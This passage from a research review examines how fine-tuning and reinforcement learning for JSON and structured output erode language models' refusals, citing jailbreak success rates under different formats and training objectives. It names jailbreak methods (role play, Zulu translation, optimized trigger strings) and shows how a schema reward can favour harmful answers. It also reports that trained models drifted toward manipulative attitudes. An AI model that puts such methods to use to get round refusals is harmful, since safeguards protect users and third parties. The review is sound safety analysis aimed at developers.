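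Developers can also mix refusals of harmful requests into the training data. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero on test requests similar to the added examples. But when Lyu and colleagues combined harmful requests with math problems, the rate stayed high despite the added refusals. The separate safety prompt reduced it substantially.

These results matter for structured output because a deployed model normally receives every message in its training template. At the support desk, a dangerous request arrives in the same format and with the same system message as any other customer message. The company could keep the schema in the system message during training and add the safety text only at deployment. Lyu and colleagues did not test that arrangement, since none of their tasks involved a schema.

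### The same answers in JSON, lists and prose

A more direct test of format comes from 奥田 and 鶴岡 (2026), in *ファインチューニングにおける学習データの形式情報が LLM の安全性に与える影響*, a Japanese conference paper published without peer review. The researchers, whose names are Okuda and Tsuruoka in Roman letters, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,425 how-to requests and answers. They kept the requests the same and used a program to convert the answers into three formats:

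- prose, as in the original text
- a list, with each sentence on its own line after a dash
- JSON, with the sentences in an array under the field name "procedure"

The prose, list and JSON training sets had identical content. The models were tested on 1,320 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5. The attack success rate was 6.0% before fine-tuning, 45.1% after training on prose, 61.2% after lists and 72.0% after JSON.

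This is good evidence that format alone can affect how much refusal a model loses. But training on prose answers alone raised the ASR by 39.1 percentage points, about 59% of the increase with JSON, so most of the damage would have happened without any special format. The task may have contributed, because a harmful request for instructions resembles a harmless one, and the model had just trained on more than a thousand requests for instructions. A support-desk model that sorts messages into categories might lose less of its refusal.

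The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting point for fine-tuning. A model this small may score the same harmful text differently in JSON and in prose. Human ratings of a sample from each format would show whether it did.

奥田 and 鶴岡 suggest that JSON does more damage because it is easier to learn. Its punctuation and field names repeat in every answer, and the training loss was lowest for JSON. On their account, the model learns this pattern first, and its strong tendency to produce the pattern overrides its tendency to refuse.

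They tested the idea with ProMoT, an existing method that separates learning a format from learning content. It has three stages:

1. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts 32 artificial tokens placed before each request. These tokens should absorb whatever all the answers share, such as the JSON structure.
2. The tokens stay fixed and in place while training adjusts the model's weights. Since the tokens already predict the format, the weights should mainly learn the content.
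3. Software removes the tokens before anyone uses the model.

After ProMoT on prose, the attack success rate (ASR) was 8.8% instead of 45.1%. The pattern was similar for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with JSON. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised its ASR from 3.3% to 22.7%, while ProMoT raised it only to 3.6%.

The ProMoT models were safer partly because they learned less of the task. Their how-to answers were less similar in meaning to the reference answers than those of the ordinary SFT models. Raising the prose model's learning rate fourfold closed that gap and left an ASR of 13.2%. At ten times the original rate, the ASR reached 56.5%, higher than with ordinary SFT, with no further gain on the task.

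Lyu and colleagues' results also suggest another explanation for ProMoT's success. The model is trained with the artificial tokens in its prompt but tested on harmful requests without them, and such a difference between training and test prompts can preserve refusal even without separating format from content. Testing the ProMoT model with the tokens still in place would help to distinguish the two explanations.

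ProMoT is an awkward remedy for models that need structured output, because removing the tokens is meant to remove the format too. A developer would have to restore JSON output with an instruction or constrained decoding, and either might itself weaken refusal.

### Harmless data that trains refusals away

Wang and colleagues found that a model can become more willing to help with harmful requests after training on harmless requests that it would originally have refused, each paired with a harmless answer. On the 520 requests described above, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average harm score to 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

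The effect carried over to harmful requests only when training changed the model's behaviour substantially and the model could not make that change by relying on a superficial feature of the training requests. An automatic content filter flagged none of the training examples, so screening the data for harmful text would not have revealed the danger.

This mechanism can't explain why JSON did more damage than prose in 奥田 and 鶴岡's experiment, because the requests were the same in every format. It could still affect the support desk. Some customers write messages that sound threatening or mention weapons, drugs or self-harm, and the correct training answer to these is an ordinary object with a category and a priority. If the original model would have refused many of those messages, fine-tuning teaches it to fill in the object instead of refusing.

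A developer can check for this by running the original model on the training messages and counting its refusals. The original model refused 34.2% of the requests in Wang and colleagues' damaging data, but only 2.0% of the Alpaca examples selected with He and colleagues' method. A model trained on a support-desk set with a refusal rate near 34% would need a careful safety test. A low rate would be only partly reassuring, because He and colleagues' examples badly damaged Llama 2.

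### Six training objectives compared

Besides the data, fine-tuning involves a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives using the same tasks, learning rate and batch size. All training used LoRA instead of updating all the weights. The tasks were school mathematics, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity questions.

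The table describes the objectives and gives the average ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on mathematics, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | How it trains the model | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reproduces example answers | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Favours the better of two answers | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Adds a control token such as "safe" or "unsafe" to the prompt | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
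| Inoculation prompting | Adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
| Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) | Combines SFT with a preference between two answers | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| KL-regularized fine-tuning | Adds a penalty for moving away from the original model | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

Inoculation prompting is meant to teach the model to associate bad behaviour with an explicit request for it, so that the model behaves well without such a request.

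To measure the ASR, Vennemeyer and colleagues applied five known jailbreaks to a standard set of harmful requests and used a fixed classifier to judge the answers. The jailbreaks included role play, a demand for a cheerful opening and translation into Zulu. The table averages the results of tests at several points between 25,000 and 800,000 training tokens.

At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the objectives had similar ASRs. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, ASR had risen most steeply with SFT and DPO and was lowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO and inoculation prompting had similar ASRs (8.7% and 9.3%), but the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 60.0% for ORPO. Four other models showed the same broad pattern. At 25,000 tokens, results depended mostly on the model, and by 400,000 they depended increasingly on the objective.

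Those amounts are realistic for a structured-output task. If a support-desk example is 150 tokens long, 50,000 tokens is about 330 examples and 400,000 is about 2,700. A company with a few thousand examples would be in the range where the objectives differed, and a safety check early in training could miss the problem.

The averages give much weaker support for the ranking. On mathematics, SFT has the second-lowest ASR and KL-regularized training the highest. On the other three tasks, every average lies between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of 1.7 to 1.9 points, so the objectives are hard to tell apart. An average over all budgets can hide a late rise, but the table fits poorly with the claim that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable. The objectives separate most clearly by training budget after training on mathematics, for a single jailbreak that asks the model to play a character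 without restrictions.

The objectives also differ in whether their training data includes information about safety. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO, while SFT used only the task's example answers. ORPO's low ASR may come partly from this information, but it was not enough by itself to make DPO do better than SFT.

Two of the printed formulas raise further doubts. The DPO formula omits the reference model, which normally limits how far the trained model drifts from it. The KL-regularized formula subtracts the KL term from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward drift. These may be misprints, but if the code followed the formulas, the results for both objectives would need to be rechecked.

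At 400,000 tokens and above, SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting also shifted the models' questionnaire answers towards endorsing manipulative, narcissistic and callous attitudes, while ORPO and KL-regularized training produced no measurable change. Inoculation prompting therefore seemed to help against jailbreaks without preventing this shift.

All six objectives learn from prepared answers. None of them is reinforcement learning (RL), so *Objective Matters* can't show whether RL protects refusal.

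### A bound on safety loss in reinforcement learning

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check, can improve a model's skills without weakening its safety. It also derives a limit on how much safety can change. The study rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and working code. A JSON parser could also supply a verifiable reward, but the study did not use one.

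They picture a model as first choosing a general path for its answer, such as refusing or solving a problem step by step, and then writing the words. For a given prompt, path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. Training changes how often the model takes each path but not g or s. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

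p\*(r) = p_ref(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z,

where p_ref(r) is the original model's probability of taking the path and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Paths that earn more reward become more common, and a larger β makes the change smaller.

If w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), the average probability of a safe answer changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w],

where E[w] is the average of w under the original model and the covariance, Cov(s, w), measures whether safe paths tend to earn more or less reward than unsafe ones. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. Without independence, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit, the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new and original distributions. This divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

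Independence is plausible for mathematics but not for a reward that checks only the schema. Suppose that a dangerous message appears in the support desk's training data. The original model refuses in prose 90% of the time and writes a valid object with harmful text in the summary 10% of the time. The refusal earns 0 because it isn't JSON, and the harmful object earns 1. With β at 0.5, w is 1 for the refusal and e², or 7.39, for the object. The ideal trained model therefore writes the harmful object with probability

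(0.1 × 7.39) / (0.1 × 7.39 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45.

The share of safe answers falls from 90% to 55%, exactly the 0.35 drop the covariance formula gives. The worst-case limit for the same example is 1.17, which is no use to the developer because a probability can't change by more than 1.

A smaller β makes the problem worse. Hu and Wu used 0.05 in RL-Struct, a value at which the ideal model in this example would almost always write the harmful object. Cho and colleagues used even smaller values, 0.001 and 0.0001. Actual training stops long before reaching that ideal, so the safety of their models can't depend much on the KL penalty imposing a tight limit. It depends more on whether the reward favours unsafe answers and how long training lasts.

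The theory also gives little information about prompts that never appear in training. In their favourable case, Cho and colleagues assume that every answer outside the target task earns zero reward, so the ideal model would treat harmful requests exactly as before. In practice, training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses for other requests, and only a test can show how this affects refusal.

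### What the reinforcement-learning tests found

Cho and colleagues tested original and fine-tuned models on 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets. Across their comparisons, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 points after SFT.

The two averages cover different starting models. The table gives the share of harmful answers for three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One was trained with RL on mathematics problems, and the other two, OpenThinker and s1.1, were trained with SFT on reasoning examples.

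| Test set | Requests | Original | RL | SFT, OpenThinker | SFT, s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of harms | 1,000 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 50.3% |
| Hate speech | 178 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 16.0% | 14.0% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| Harmful questions | 100 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 33.0% | 45.0% |

RL did much less damage to safety than SFT here, but it still raised the share of harmful answers on the largest test set by 5.8 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. The overall average hides this increase partly because it includes a mathematics model that was unusually unsafe before training. On the same test set, that model's share of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0% after one form of RL.

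The comparison with SFT is also uncontrolled. Other groups trained the two SFT models on their own data, so the difference could come from the training examples as much as from the method. Zheng and colleagues' experiment used the same prompts for both methods and also found a lower ASR on one set of harmful requests after RL than after SFT of all the weights. However, half of its prompts contained conflicting instructions. Cho and colleagues also added no jailbreak wording to the harmful requests, so their results show how readily the models answered such requests, not how well they resisted jailbreak attempts.

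### Preference training and optimized triggers

Jailbreak resistance may also depend on how the original developer taught the model to refuse. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) tested 13 open models against triggers, which are strings of text optimized to make a model answer harmful requests. Six of the models had learned safety through preference methods, including DPO and RL from human feedback, and the others only through SFT.

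The preference-trained models were much harder to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful answers above the model's usual rate. In a comparison that included additional models trained with SFT, 100 steps of optimization did not raise the share in two of the preference-trained models but raised it by at least 40 percentage points in the SFT models. Even triggers optimized directly against Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its share by an average of only 4 percentage points.

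Ordinary safety tests did not reveal this difference. Without a trigger, one SFT model trained on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fewer harmful answers on average than one of the preference-trained models, but triggers still jailbroke it quickly. A low ASR on plain harmful requests therefore doesn't show that a model will resist a determined attacker.

Preference training showed no advantage in the one matched comparison. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset with SFT and with DPO, and triggers jailbroke both versions about equally fast and often. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well. They also note that several of the larger preference-trained models had been extensively tested by human attackers. The advantage seen in unmatched comparisons could therefore come from better safety data, larger scale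 or more testing rather than preference training itself.

Meade and colleagues found that preference-trained models resisted triggers, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found that task training with DPO left a model more vulnerable. These results are compatible because the first study examined training meant to make models safe and the second examined training for unrelated tasks. A developer who starts with a robust model can still weaken it by fine-tuning it for such a task.

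### Training with a schema reward

None of these studies measured jailbreaks before and after training a model with a reward for following a schema. 奥田 and 鶴岡 used JSON, but only with SFT. Cho and colleagues used RL, but rewarded correct answers and working code. Hu and Wu rewarded valid JSON in RL-Struct, but did not measure jailbreaks. Whether RL on a schema preserves refusal is therefore an open question, and we can't infer the answer from the good results with mathematics rewards.

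If the training messages are all harmless and the original model never refuses them, a schema reward has no refusals to penalize, so RL might preserve refusal about as well as it did with mathematics. If the messages include dangerous requests, the reward can directly reduce safety, because it scores a refusal in prose as malformed output.

Adding a "declined" value to the schema would only partly solve this. Suppose the original model in the earlier example refuses in prose 85% of the time, returns a valid "declined" object 5% of the time and writes the harmful object 10% of the time. Both objects get a reward of 1 because both are valid. With β still at 0.5, the ideal trained model writes the harmful object 38% of the time, compared with 45% without the "declined" value and 10% before training. For dangerous messages, the reward would also have to score harmful objects low, which requires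 a harm classifier or labelled examples as well as a parser.

Until someone runs the experiment, a developer has to compare each fine-tuned model with the model it came from. The harmful requests should use the same template as customers' messages, since Lyu and colleagues found the greatest damage there. Some should include jailbreaks, since plain requests did not reveal the weakness in Meade and colleagues' SFT models. Testing at several points in training would show whether the ASR is still rising. Training a second model on the same answers in prose would show how much of any increase comes from the schema rather than the task.
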